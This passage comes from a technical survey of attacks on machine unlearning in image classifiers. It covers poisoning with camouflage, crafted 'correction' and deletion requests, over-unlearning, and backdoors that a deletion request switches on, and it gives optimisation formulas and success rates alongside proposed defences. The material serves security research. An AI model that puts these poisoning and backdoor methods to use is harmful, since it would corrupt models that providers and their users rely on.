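Pawelczyk and colleagues also built a test that does not require an attack on the model's predictions. They added random noise to 750 training images and later checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of noise that was not used in training, the test flagged 2.8 per cent of the planted noise before unlearning. Perfect unlearning would lower this to 1 per cent. Continued training left it at 2.8 per cent, and continued training with added noise lowered it to 1.5. Most of the methods had done well on the usual check, which uses the model's output to infer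 whether a record was in the training data. A provider that relied on this check could wrongly believe it had removed the data's effects.

They offer two explanations. Poison moves the parameters further than ordinary data does, so a short update can't fully bring them back. In a small regression test, it took 3,200 clean records to shift the model as far as 1,000 poisoned ones did. Poison also seems to move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data doesn't undo the change.

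### Would poor unlearning blunt the attack?

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the deletion of poison but not of camouflage, so the effect of a weak unlearning method on this attack can only be inferred. Camouflage is made with the same gradient matching as targeted poison, so a weak method would plausibly leave some of its effect behind. The model might then still classify the target image of a deer correctly, and the attacker's deletion request would fail to activate the poison.

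The only direct test of an approximate method on a neural network fits this loosely. In Amnesiac Unlearning, the provider stores the parameter change from every training batch. To delete a record, it subtracts the changes from all batches that contained the record, then trains briefly on the remaining data. Di and colleagues found that the target was misclassified afterwards in two trials out of five, compared with four or five out of five for most of the retrained networks. But general accuracy was about 76 per cent after unlearning, compared with 91.3 per cent for a clean model, and the method needed about 200 gigabytes of memory, so few providers would want to run it this way.

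There are also reasons to doubt that approximate unlearning protects against this attack. In the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the data left after deletion were clean, but in a camouflage attack they include the poison. Further training on them would push the model towards the mistake, with no camouflage to counteract it. Gradient ascent on the camouflage could be worse. The attacker built the camouflage so that its gradient aligns with the gradient for the target's correct label, so raising the loss on the camouflage should also raise the loss on that label. This might make the model misclassify the target more reliably than retraining would, though nobody seems to have tested it.

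Di and colleagues expect their attack to work against any unlearning method with a formal guarantee, because such a method must produce nearly the same models as retraining. Marchant and colleagues used a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Under that guarantee, if retraining leaves the target correctly classified 20 per cent of the time, the unlearned model can classify it correctly at most roughly e × 20 per cent of the time, or about 54 per cent. The attack would still succeed in at least about 46 per cent of cases, and a stricter guarantee would raise that minimum towards 80 per cent.

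## Attacks made only through deletion requests (2023–2024)

In the camouflage attack, the attacker plants several hundred crafted images before training. Three papers from 2023 study direct attacks, which skip that step. In some of these attacks, the attacker chooses genuine records to delete, and in others the attacker submits altered records for deletion.

### Corrections that turn a bird into a dog

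A user may ask the provider to unlearn only part of a record, for example by claiming that a photograph contains noise or shows something private. In August 2023, Qian, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* how an attacker can abuse such requests. The attacker submits small, crafted changes to training images as "corrections", and the updated model then mislabels a test image that she chose in advance.

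The attacker looks for changes δ that fool the updated model on as many targets as possible:

maximise Σ_s 1[F(x_s; θ′) = y_s]

where θ′ = U(θ, D, δ) and no pixel value changes by more than ε

x_s is a target image, y_s is the wrong label the attacker wants it to receive, and F(x_s; θ′) is the label that the updated model assigns. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. U is the provider's unlearning method, which turns the parameters θ into θ′ by replacing each image x_p in the request with x_p − δ_p. The limit ε was usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, half of what Di and colleagues mostly allowed.

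A count that jumps from 0 to 1 gives the attacker no gradient to follow, so for each target she minimises a smoother quantity:

max(highest score of any other label − score of y_s, −β)

Suppose the model gives a picture a score of 5.3 for "bird" and 2.1 for "dog". The difference is 3.2, and the attack succeeds once it falls below zero. β sets how far below zero the attacker tries to push it. In each round, she computes the model that the provider's update would produce, measures the difference under that model and adjusts the pixels to lower it. Qian and colleagues ran 180 rounds against approximate methods and 60 against SISA.

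She therefore has to reproduce the provider's update herself. The simplest one they attacked is a first-order method from Warnecke and colleagues:

θ′ = θ − τ(ĝ − g)

g is the sum of the loss gradients on the original images, ĝ is the same sum on the corrected ones, and τ is the step size. The step raises the loss on the originals and lowers it on the corrections. In the main experiments the attacker had white-box access, so she could compute all of this exactly.

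On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attacker tried to have birds labelled as dogs by altering 2 to 10 per cent of the training images (1,000 to 5,000). At 6 per cent, the attack succeeded about 76 per cent of the time against the first-order method, 87 per cent against Amnesiac Unlearning and 79 per cent against unrolling SGD, which adds back the deleted data's gradients as computed at the start of training. Random changes had almost no effect, except against Amnesiac Unlearning, where their success rate reached 36.5 per cent once the request covered 10 per cent of the images.

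SISA did not stop the attack. Qian and colleagues split 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 across five shards and let the attacker alter images in three of them, enough to decide a majority vote. The attack succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time when the attacker altered 4 per cent of the images and 97.5 per cent when she altered 10 per cent. The provider retrains these shards on the altered images, so in this case the attack is ordinary data poisoning carried out after the first training run.

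The attacker does not need the provider's parameters. When she prepared the changes on a surrogate model with a different architecture and altered 8 per cent of the images, success rates ranged from 43 to 93 per cent. She sends no queries to the real model, but she needs data to train the surrogate, and Qian and colleagues describe no test with substitute data. Controlling enough records is probably harder. Altering 6 per cent of CIFAR-10 means changing 3,000 images, five times as many as Di and colleagues planted in their main experiment, and the provider must accept that she owns them all.

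### A defence that looks at gradients

Qian and colleagues also propose a defence. As in gradient matching, the altered images' gradients must resemble that of the mislabelled target, so they should differ noticeably from those of other images in their class.

The provider carries out the request, then computes the loss gradient of every record under the updated model. Within each class, it searches for medoids, the records whose gradients lie closest to those of the records around them. A record unlike any other becomes a medoid on its own. The provider treats these isolated records as suspicious and unlearns them too.

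In every reported test, the defence cut the attack's success rate to 5 per cent or less, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. With SISA, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that the attack had substantially reduced the model's general accuracy. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, the defence lowered the attacked model's accuracy from about 88.6 per cent to about 83 per cent when the deletion request covered 4 per cent of the records, but raised it from about 77 per cent to about 82 per cent when the request covered 8 per cent.

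The provider needs the whole training set for this defence, and it will also unlearn unusual records from honest users. Qian and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to keep her gradients ordinary.

### Choosing which genuine records to delete

The same research group then studied requests that delete complete records. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, NeurIPS, December 2023) distinguishes static attacks, where the attacker submits all her requests at once, from sequential attacks, where she makes them one at a time as the model changes.

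In the static attack she has a pool of training records that she can have deleted, and she must decide which to name. If she controls 1,000 records and wants to delete 100, there are more than 10¹³⁹ possible forget sets. She can't try them all, and a yes-or-no choice has no gradient. Zhao and colleagues get around this by giving each record a sliding weight. For the influence-function update, the model she expects after deletion becomes

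θ′ = θ + H⁻¹ Σ_p w_p g_p

w_p = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ(2ω_p − 1)))

where g_p is the record's loss gradient, ω_p is a number between 0 and 1 that she can adjust, and φ controls how sharply w_p switches from "keep" to "delete". With φ = 10, an ω_p of 0.8 gives a weight of about 0.998 and an ω_p of 0.2 gives about 0.002. She adjusts all the ω_p together to lower her attack loss, then requests deletion of the records that finish at 0.5 or above.

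Zhao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a collection of 70,692 health survey responses. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model gave the target the wrong label the attacker wanted.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes, chosen records | Diabetes, random records | CIFAR-10, chosen records | CIFAR-10, random records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 100% | 4% | 80% | 8% |
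| Second-order (influence function) | 100% | 6% | 82% | 10% |
| Unrolling SGD | 100% | 4% | 78% | 6% |
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 98% | 8% | 74% | 4% |
| SISA | 74% | 47% | 67% | 13% |

With SISA on Diabetes, deleting random records worked 47 per cent of the time, so the attack's result there is weaker than it looks. Random deletion may work this often because retraining changes some borderline predictions whichever records are removed. On CIFAR-10, the attack beats random deletion by a wide margin for every method.

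The attack also affects similar inputs. After finding a forget set that worked on one test record, Zhao and colleagues checked the 50 test records most like it. The same deletions produced the attacker's chosen wrong label for all of them on Diabetes with unrolling SGD, and for 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 with Amnesiac Unlearning.

In a separate test the attacker deleted 1 to 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, all from a single class, and success rose with the size of the request. Five per cent is 2,500 images, half of that class's training images. Deletions can also do harm without any optimisation. Zhao and colleagues deleted randomly chosen white defendants, the smaller group, from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and the model's treatment of black and white people became less equal.

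The attack often worked even when the attacker guessed the model or unlearning method wrongly. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 68 to 100 per cent of the time with surrogates of a different architecture, counting any wrong label as success. On Diabetes, it succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of attempts when she prepared the request for one of the first-order, second-order and unrolling SGD methods and the provider used another. The attacker therefore has less need to know the unlearning method, at least among methods that edit the parameters using gradients. The test did not include SISA.

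### An attacker in the request queue

The sequential attack instead requires the attacker, who owns no training data, to sit between the users and the provider. She watches requests to add, delete or modify records as they arrive and decides whether to tamper with each one. She can't go back to a request once it has gone through.

Zhao and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices in which each one affects the situation the next starts from. The situation at step t is the current parameters θ_t and the incoming request. The attacker can let the request pass or alter it. If the request is to add or modify a record, she makes a small change to the new version. If it is a deletion request, she turns it into a modification, so the record stays in the training set in altered form. The provider then updates the model, and the next request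 arrives.

Her goal is to move the model towards a harmful one, θ_target, which she has prepared with a static attack. She wants to minimise

E[Σ_t γ^t ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_target‖] + Σ_t k_t

The distance in the first term measures how far the model still is from the one the attacker wants, and the factor γ gives later steps less weight. k_t is 1 if she tampers with request t and 0 if she doesn't, so the second term discourages her from tampering so often that she gets caught.

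To make these decisions, she trains a neural network that takes the parameters and the request as input and outputs a proposed change and a probability. She tampers when the probability is at least 0.5. She doesn't know which requests will come next, so she estimates their distribution from the ones she has seen and trains the network on simulated queues. The training method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses a second network that predicts the long-run penalty of each change. In principle she would update the estimate and retrain as new requests come in, but in the experiments she trained once, on data from before the attack.

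The experiments used queues of 300 requests, the first-order unlearning method and three fairly simple datasets: synthetic records, the Adult census data, and the ones and sevens from MNIST. The attack moved the model steadily closer to the attacker's target, while random tampering and no tampering did not bring it there. The reported measure is the distance between parameters, so the results don't show how many predictions changed. A theorem bounds how much less effective the attack is when the attacker estimates the queue imperfectly, but its assumptions about the loss function do not hold for deep networks.

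Zhao and colleagues call this a very restricted setting because the attacker has no training data, but in other respects it is the most demanding attack in this section. The attacker must read the full parameters after every update, see other people's records, rewrite their deletion requests unnoticed and predict the effect of each rewrite. A customer of the service can do none of this. A corrupt employee or an intruder in the provider's systems perhaps could, but might have easier ways to damage the model.

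### Making a service forget too much

The attacker in the third paper needs much less access. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024) describes a developer who trains a model and hands it to a cloud company to run. A user whose data went into the model can upload those records to the company's server and have them unlearned. She has only black-box access and sees the probability the model gives each label.

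The server in this scenario has a test set but no training data. Users may not want the cloud company to store their records, and holding fewer records makes it easier to comply with privacy law. Without training data, the server can't retrain, so it uses an unlearning method that needs only the uploaded records. Hu and colleagues mostly used Warnecke and colleagues' first-order update, with images of random noise in place of the corrected versions.

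This leaves the server nothing to compare an upload with. If a user sends an aeroplane photograph with slightly altered pixels, the server can check that it looks like an aeroplane and that the model's prediction matches the label, but it has never had the original. The developer could send the server a hash of every training record. Hu and colleagues object that the hashes might reveal whose data the developer used, and that an honest user's file would fail the check if she had converted it from PNG to JPEG. The server could also try to infer from the model's outputs whether it was trained on a record. Such tests require a lot of computation and are not very accurate on models that generalise well.

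Hu and colleagues call the resulting harm over-unlearning, because the model loses more than it would if it unlearned the genuine records. Their simplest way to cause it is blending. The attacker mixes each of her aeroplanes with a picture from another class, such as a cat:

x′ = (1 − r)·x + r·x_cat

If the cat image makes up 30% of the mixture (r = 0.3), a pixel with value 200 in the aeroplane image and 100 in the cat image becomes 170. The attacker submits the mixture for deletion with whatever label the model currently gives it. When the server unlearns the mixture, it also removes some of what the model learned about cats.

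The more elaborate version, pushing, moves each image towards the model's decision boundary, where a tiny change in the picture is enough to change the label. Hu and colleagues expect the model to change more when it unlearns such borderline images. The attacker can't compute gradients, so she estimates them from the model's answers. She raises one colour value by a small amount h, queries the model again and calculates

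g_j = (f(x + h·e_j) − f(x)) / h

where f measures how far the image is from being misclassified and e_j picks out the colour value she changed. She repeats this for other values and moves the image step by step. She can submit the last version that the model still labels correctly, or go one step further and submit the first one that it gets wrong.

Hu and colleagues do not report how many queries this took, although the number of queries is probably the attack's main demand on the attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so estimating the whole gradient once takes 3,073 queries. Doing this for 400 images takes about 1.2 million queries, or nearly 34 years at 100 queries a day. The technique can update a few values at a time, so the real total depends on how many steps each image needs.

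In the main experiments, a small VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or STL-10 (ten classes, with larger images). The attacker asked the server to unlearn 10 or 50 per cent of the training images in one class. The table compares overall test accuracy after an honest request and after each attack.

| Dataset | Images in request | Honest request | Blending | Pushed up to the boundary | Pushed across it |
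|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 79.3% | 73.2% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 78.7% | 65.0% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 51.1% | 50.9% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 49.7% | 49.2% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10 | 40 | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| STL-10 | 200 | 50.2% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

One class can lose far more accuracy than the model loses overall. After an honest request to unlearn 400 aeroplane images, the CIFAR-10 model still recognised 81.7 per cent of test aeroplanes. After either kind of pushing, it recognised about 29.5 per cent, and this fell to about 2 per cent when the attacker used 2,000 images. The attacker could also partly choose which mistakes the model made. When she pushed 2,000 aeroplane images towards "cat" without crossing the boundary, the model labelled 378 test aeroplanes as cats, compared with 5 after an honest request.

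Hu and colleagues consider blending unreliable because it did little to the class that the attacker blended in. With 400 half-and-half mixtures, accuracy on cats fell by 1.4 percentage points, and on CIFAR-100 and STL-10 accuracy on the blended-in class did not fall at all. But in their experiments on CIFAR-10, blending reduced overall accuracy slightly more than pushing did. Most of that loss must have been in classes other than cats, probably aeroplanes. An attacker who only wants to make the model worse would get the same result by blending, with one query per image to find out the label instead of thousands. However, a person would spot the mixtures more easily than pushed images, which on average scored about 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the originals.

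The damage depends heavily on the unlearning method. When the server instead trained briefly on the uploaded images with random wrong labels, pushing lowered overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, and often by less than 1. Architecture also mattered. Unlearning 400 pushed images lowered a ResNet's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points and the VGG network's by 5.6 to 5.7.

A server without training data still has a test set, and Hu and colleagues recommend that it monitor the model's performance. If it measured accuracy for each class after every update, it would easily detect a fall from 88 to 30 per cent on aeroplanes and could restore the previous version. It would still have to deal with the deletion request, and a more patient attacker could spread the damage over many small requests.

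### Deletions that make a model easier to fool

Deleting records can also weaken a model without causing visible errors. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a model get it wrong. Developers defend against these mainly with adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs with the correct labels. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that even random deletions reduce this protection, and that deliberately chosen ones reduce it much more.

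Their attacker picks a test image, the target, that she can't yet turn into an adversarial example. She then asks for the deletion of training images that the model represents as similar to the target, preferring those in the direction she plans to push it. This leaves few training examples near the target to stabilise the model's prediction. After 100 deletions per target, about 88 per cent of attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model succeeded. Against SISA, around 66 per cent succeeded after 50 deletions.

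A hundred images is only 0.2 per cent of CIFAR-10, but they have to be the target's 100 nearest neighbours. An attacker who owned a random 1 per cent of the training set would on average own one of them. She would need many cooperating users, or a target that closely resembles data she already holds. She must also be able to alter the target image when the model is in use, which the other attacks in this section do not require.

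### Genuine records and altered ones

Genuine records pass record matching, so the provider needs other checks. It can confirm that the requester has a right to every record she names, and it can test the updated model before deploying it. The ownership check is probably the stronger obstacle, because the most damaging records may belong to many different people. But if she does own them, privacy law may oblige the provider to delete them even if the deletion damages the model.

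Altered records are easier to catch in principle, but the check depends on how the attacker introduces the alteration. Hu and colleagues' attacker passes off a changed image as the original, so a provider that kept the original could delete that instead. Qian and colleagues' attacker openly asks for a change. Finding the original proves only that the record exists, and the provider must still judge whether a correction of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel is honest. In the sequential attack, someone rewrites the user's genuine request in transit. A digital signature from the user would expose the change, unless the attacker could also tamper with the system that verifies it.

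## Backdoors that a deletion request switches on (2023–2024)

Di and colleagues' camouflage attack makes a model misclassify one chosen picture. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker because it works on any input that carries the trigger. For example, poison samples could train a traffic-sign model to classify every sign with a small white square in the corner as "80 km/h". The attacker could then make the model misread any sign she can reach by putting a white square sticker on it.

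An ordinary backdoor is active as soon as training ends, when the provider is most likely to look for it. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign arbitrary images to each class, and flag the model if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Scanning takes a lot of computation, so a provider may well scan before release but not after every deletion. A backdoor that stays inactive until a deletion could pass the scan before release.

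The attacker therefore wants two things:

before deletion: P[F(x ⊕ t; θ) = y_t] is low

after deletion: P[F(x ⊕ t; θ′) = y_t] is high

Here x ⊕ t is an input with the trigger t added, y_t is the label the attacker wants, and F is the label the model assigns. The model has parameters θ before the deletion and θ′ after it. Each probability is an attack success rate, measured on inputs whose true label is not y_t. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs should also stay about the same, or the provider will notice. Adding poison strengthens the backdoor but also makes it harder to hide.

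### A grey square with the right and wrong labels

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, built such a backdoor for an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor anyone else's data. She doesn't query the provider's model or train a surrogate. She stamps a 4 × 4 square into the bottom right corner of some images:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·α·t

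The mask m is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, t is white, and α sets the brightness, so α = 0.5 gives a mid-grey square. The poison samples carry the square and the wrong label y_t. The camouflage samples also carry the square but keep their correct labels, which trains the model to ignore the square. Making the camouflage squares brighter than the poison squares strengthens this effect.

Zhang and colleagues had the provider delete the camouflage a tenth at a time and retrain from scratch after each step. The table shows the success rates before the first deletion and after the last.

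| Dataset | Poison samples | Poisoning rate | Camouflage samples, all deleted | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 0.08% | 150 | 4.84% | 93.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 0.08% | 100 | 1.90% | 88.95% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 300 | 0.86% | 600 | 5.09% | 78.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 0.60% | 100 | 0.45% | 77.66% |

Deleting the first half of the camouflage raised the attack's success rate by only 9.6 percentage points on average, and deleting the second half added another 72. A provider that scanned the model after the first few requests could easily miss the backdoor. But the attacker needs the provider to grant nearly all her requests. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was only 57.9 per cent when a tenth of the camouflage remained.

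A second version targets one image and its near copies. The attacker plants five noisy copies with the wrong label and 15 with the correct one (ten on CIFAR-10). The attack's success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent after the deletion on all four datasets. Di and colleagues planted 600 images with less reliable results, but labelled them all correctly. Zhang and colleagues' poison includes plainly mislabelled images, so it suits only a service that accepts users' labels without much checking.

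SISA makes the attack more demanding because it spreads the planted images across shards, and each shard's model needs enough of them for the attack to work. With nine shards, the attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,500 poison and 1,000 camouflage samples. This protection also lowered accuracy from 87.2 to 78.4 per cent.

Neural Cleanse did not find the backdoor before the deletions. Its anomaly score averaged 1.06, and it raises an alarm only above 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest screening the deletion requests instead. Poison and camouflage pull the model in opposite directions, so the model should be less certain about camouflage than about clean records. The provider can measure this uncertainty with the Gini impurity:

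1 − Σ_c P_c²

where P_c is the probability the model gives class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an impurity of 0.02, while 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.42. The provider rejects requests for records above some threshold. For the square trigger, a random camouflage sample scored higher than a random clean one 77 to 92 per cent of the time before any deletions. With five shards this fell to between 65 and 79 per cent.

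An attacker who knew nothing about the model would also have to guess the right amount of camouflage, which differed sixfold between datasets.

### Backdoors without camouflage

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, dropped the camouflage, and in one version the poison too. Their attacker contributes a large share of the training set and chooses which of her own records to delete. In the version without poison, she designs the trigger at the same time, by solving

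minimise α·Σ_k L(x_k, y_k; θ′) + β·Σ_k L(x_k + τ, y_t; θ′) + γ·Σ_j ω_j

where no value in the trigger τ exceeds ε

The x_k are images from the attacker's own test set, L is the loss, and θ′ is the model she expects after the deletion. The first sum keeps accuracy high on ordinary images, and the second makes the model give triggered images the label y_t. The third counts the deleted records, since ω_j is 1 if she deletes record j and 0 if she keeps it. α, β and γ balance the three sums. As in Zhao and colleagues' static attack, she replaces each yes-or-no choice with a continuous weight so that she can use gradients. She then improves the trigger and the forget set in turn.

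In the version with poison, the attacker picks the trigger in advance and adds it to correctly labelled images from the target class. The trigger changes an image's mid- and high-frequency components, and people notice this less than a visible patch. She plants only enough poison for a weak backdoor, then strengthens it by asking for some of her records to be deleted.

The results below use CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and the first-order unlearning method of Warnecke and colleagues. Accuracy before deletion was about 91 per cent. The rows with poison use a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, or about 500 images.

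| Version | Share of training set held | Share of training set deleted | Success before | Success after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 10% | 2.1% | not reported | 72.3% | 87.1% |
| No poison | 30% | 3.5% | not reported | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| No poison | 50% | 4.1% | not reported | 92.3% | 78.9% |
| Poison | 10% | 1.6% | 37.4% | 58.4% | 86.1% |
| Poison | 30% | 4.1% | 37.4% | 73.9% | 81.2% |
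| Poison | 50% | 3.9% | 37.4% | 86.3% | 79.4% |

These holdings are very large, since even 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 photographs. The attacker deletes 800 to 1,050 of them. Without poison, success ranged from 65 to 81 per cent against the second-order method and from 58 to 86 per cent against unrolling SGD.

The experiments don't establish that the backdoor without poison was inactive before the deletion, because the "before" figures are missing. A small pattern found by optimisation can fool many models that nobody has tampered with, so this trigger might already have worked reasonably well. The baseline doesn't rule this out, because it combined random deletions with a random trigger, and either could explain its low success rate of about 2 per cent.

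With poison, the deletions clearly have an effect, since deleting the same number of random records left success at 24 to 31 per cent, below the original 37.4. But the trigger already worked more than a third of the time before any deletion, so it was hardly inactive, even though Liu, Wang and colleagues say that the model shows no obvious backdoor behaviour at that stage. With half as much poison, success was 23 per cent before deletion and 45 to 71 per cent after. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) later developed a similar approach, which spreads a weak signal over several classes and amplifies it by deleting unpoisoned records.

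Both versions have a white-box and a black-box form. In the black-box form, the attacker sends images to the provider's model, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. She then uses the surrogate to prepare the attack.

The attack was much weaker without access to the model's parameters. With 40 per cent of the training data and no poison, the white-box attacker succeeded about 88 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18. The black-box attacker succeeded 57 per cent of the time with a surrogate of the same architecture, but only 22.3 per cent with a MobileNetV2 surrogate. Across all pairs of mismatched architectures, success ranged from 22 to 61 per cent without poison and from 49 to 72 per cent with it. An attacker who sends one query for each record she holds needs 20,000 queries.

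Both forms assume the attacker knows the unlearning method. When she guessed wrongly among the three approximate methods, the attack succeeded 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 88 per cent when she guessed correctly. The attack on SISA demanded more, as it used 3 per cent poison and required her to know the shards' models and which shards held her data.

### Stronger camouflage from a borrowed model

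Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, again used poison and camouflage images. Their attacker has black-box access and needs to control less than a tenth of the training set. She uses a surrogate model to make each camouflage image suppress the backdoor more strongly, so she needs to plant and later delete fewer of them.

She starts by downloading ConvNeXt-tiny, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and retraining its last layers on auxiliary images from the same task as the provider's model. She adds the trigger to some of these images and keeps their correct labels, which gives her a first set of camouflage. For each camouflage image z and poison image z′ she then estimates

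I(z, z′) = −∇_θ L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_x ∇_θ L(z)

This is the influence function that some providers use for unlearning, extended to pixels. The rightmost factor, ∇_x ∇_θ L(z), describes how changing the pixels of z changes its gradient with respect to the parameters during training. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts that change into a shift in the parameters, and the gradient on z′ converts the shift into a change in the loss on the poison. The poison carries the label y_t, so a higher loss on it means the trigger works less well.

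The attacker averages I over the poison images and moves each pixel of z in the direction that raises their loss:

z ← z + a · sign(average of I)

The step size a is half a brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255, and the total change may not exceed two levels. After 40 steps, the attacker retrains the surrogate's last layers on the updated images, and she repeats the process for eight rounds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind influence functions may not hold for deep networks, but the attacker needs only a roughly correct direction for each pixel.

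The auxiliary data amounted to 10 per cent of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues took them from the training set, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work with images collected elsewhere. Marchant and colleagues' experiments with substitute data had the same limitation.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker planted 600 poison samples (a poisoning rate of 1.2 per cent) and 200 camouflage samples, used a small visible patch as the trigger, and later had all the camouflage samples deleted. Huang and colleagues also reran Zhang and colleagues' attack with the same numbers of samples. PUMA, in the table, is an approximate unlearning method based on influence estimates.

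| State of the model | Success, Huang and colleagues | Success, Zhang and colleagues' attack rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| After full retraining | 100% | 100% |
| After PUMA | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| After the first-order method | 83.6% | 52.5% |

Better camouflage helps the attacker before deletion. It also helps against approximate unlearning methods, probably because they too work through gradients and so undo more when each deleted image has a stronger influence. It makes no difference after full retraining, which leaves out the camouflage images, so the backdoor then depends only on the poison.

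The 21.9 per cent rate is still rather high for a hidden backdoor. Zhang and colleagues reported 0.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 with half as many images of each kind, but with a fainter trigger and a different architecture, and their attack succeeded less often after deletion. Huang and colleagues' attacker could cut the rate to 6.9 per cent by planting 1,000 camouflage samples instead of 200, but would then have to delete five times as many.

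Retraining raised the attack's success rate from 29 to 100 per cent on MNIST (240 poison and 600 camouflage samples) and from 22 to nearly 100 per cent on traffic signs (314 poison and 99 camouflage samples). On Tiny ImageNet, with poison at 1 per cent and camouflage at 0.5 per cent, success rose from 17 to 92 per cent. Against SISA with five shards on CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 1,000 poison and 500 camouflage samples to raise success from 17 to 99.9 per cent.

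The attack also works with clean-label poison. A faint wave pattern on correctly labelled images raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 8.6 to 89.6 per cent with the usual 600 and 200 samples. On MNIST, the same pattern required a poisoning rate of 8 per cent, or 4,800 images.

### When the surrogate is the wrong architecture

Huang and colleagues prepared camouflage on three surrogates and tested each on three target architectures. The attack's success rate was 16 to 28 per cent before deletion and 75 to 90 per cent after deletion with PUMA. Using the same architecture for surrogate and target did not reliably help. The lowest rate after deletion, 74.8 per cent, came from a matching pair.

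The black-box attack without poison depends far more on its surrogate than Huang and colleagues' attack does, as the fall from 57 to 22 per cent showed. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose both the trigger and the deletions, so a poor prediction of the unlearned model ruins the attack. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the poison creates the backdoor without a surrogate, so a poor surrogate only makes the camouflage less effective.

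### Other people's requests, and further training

These experiments suggest that ordinary deletion requests weaken the attack when the provider unlearns approximately. They do not weaken it when the provider retrains from scratch. When Huang and colleagues mixed the 200 camouflage samples into a batch of 5,000 deletions, the success rate after first-order unlearning fell from 83.6 to 19.7 per cent, though with PUMA it was still 67.1 per cent. Liu, Wang and colleagues' attack without poison still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time when other users supplied 60 per cent of the deleted records.

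Further training weakens backdoors too. When a model kept training on new clean data, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 per cent after about 20 passes through the data. Huang and colleagues let their backdoor fade to 50 per cent before deleting the camouflage. Its success rate then jumped to a new peak and stayed above 50 per cent for about 80 more passes. An attacker can query the model to see when the backdoor is fading and send her deletion requests then.

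The checks that Zhang and colleagues proposed worked less well against Huang and colleagues' camouflage. With a Gini threshold that wrongly rejected 10 per cent of clean records, the new attack still succeeded 73 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 after retraining, compared with 42 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' own attack. For SISA, Zhang and colleagues also suggested comparing the shards' models, since only the model trained on a camouflage sample is likely to be confident of that sample's correct label. With three shards, this check cut the new attack's success rate to 1.7 per cent on traffic signs but left it at 92 per cent on CIFAR-10.

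A provider can still look for the backdoor after a deletion. Scanners then found the version with the visible patch, and a short round of training on clean data cut its success rate from 100 to 10 per cent. A more advanced trigger, Narcissus, evaded the scanners and still worked 90 per cent of the time after the extra training. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues address the risk of discovery by reversing the order, so that the attacker uses the backdoor first and unlearning then removes it.

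### What the attacker gives in exchange for access

Di and colleagues' attacker had the provider's clean training set and knew the model's architecture. Huang and colleagues' attacker instead used a downloaded model and auxiliary data equal to a tenth of the training set. For the computation, Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix*, allow about one hour on a machine with four consumer graphics cards to make the planted images and train the model on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues' black-box attacker mainly needs records and queries, and her attack is weaker than it would be with white-box access.

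Zhang and colleagues' attack is an exception to this pattern because it requires no model access, auxiliary data or surrogate. It may be enough against a provider that retrains from scratch, if the attacker guesses the right amount of camouflage and nobody checks her labels. The extra data and computation in Huang and colleagues' attack help most against providers that unlearn approximately or screen deletion requests. *BadFU* (2025) applied the combination of poison and camouflage to federated learning, where users train a shared model without pooling their data. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers looked for stronger backdoors that need no surrogate.

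## Requests for data the model never saw, and how providers check requests (2024–2025)

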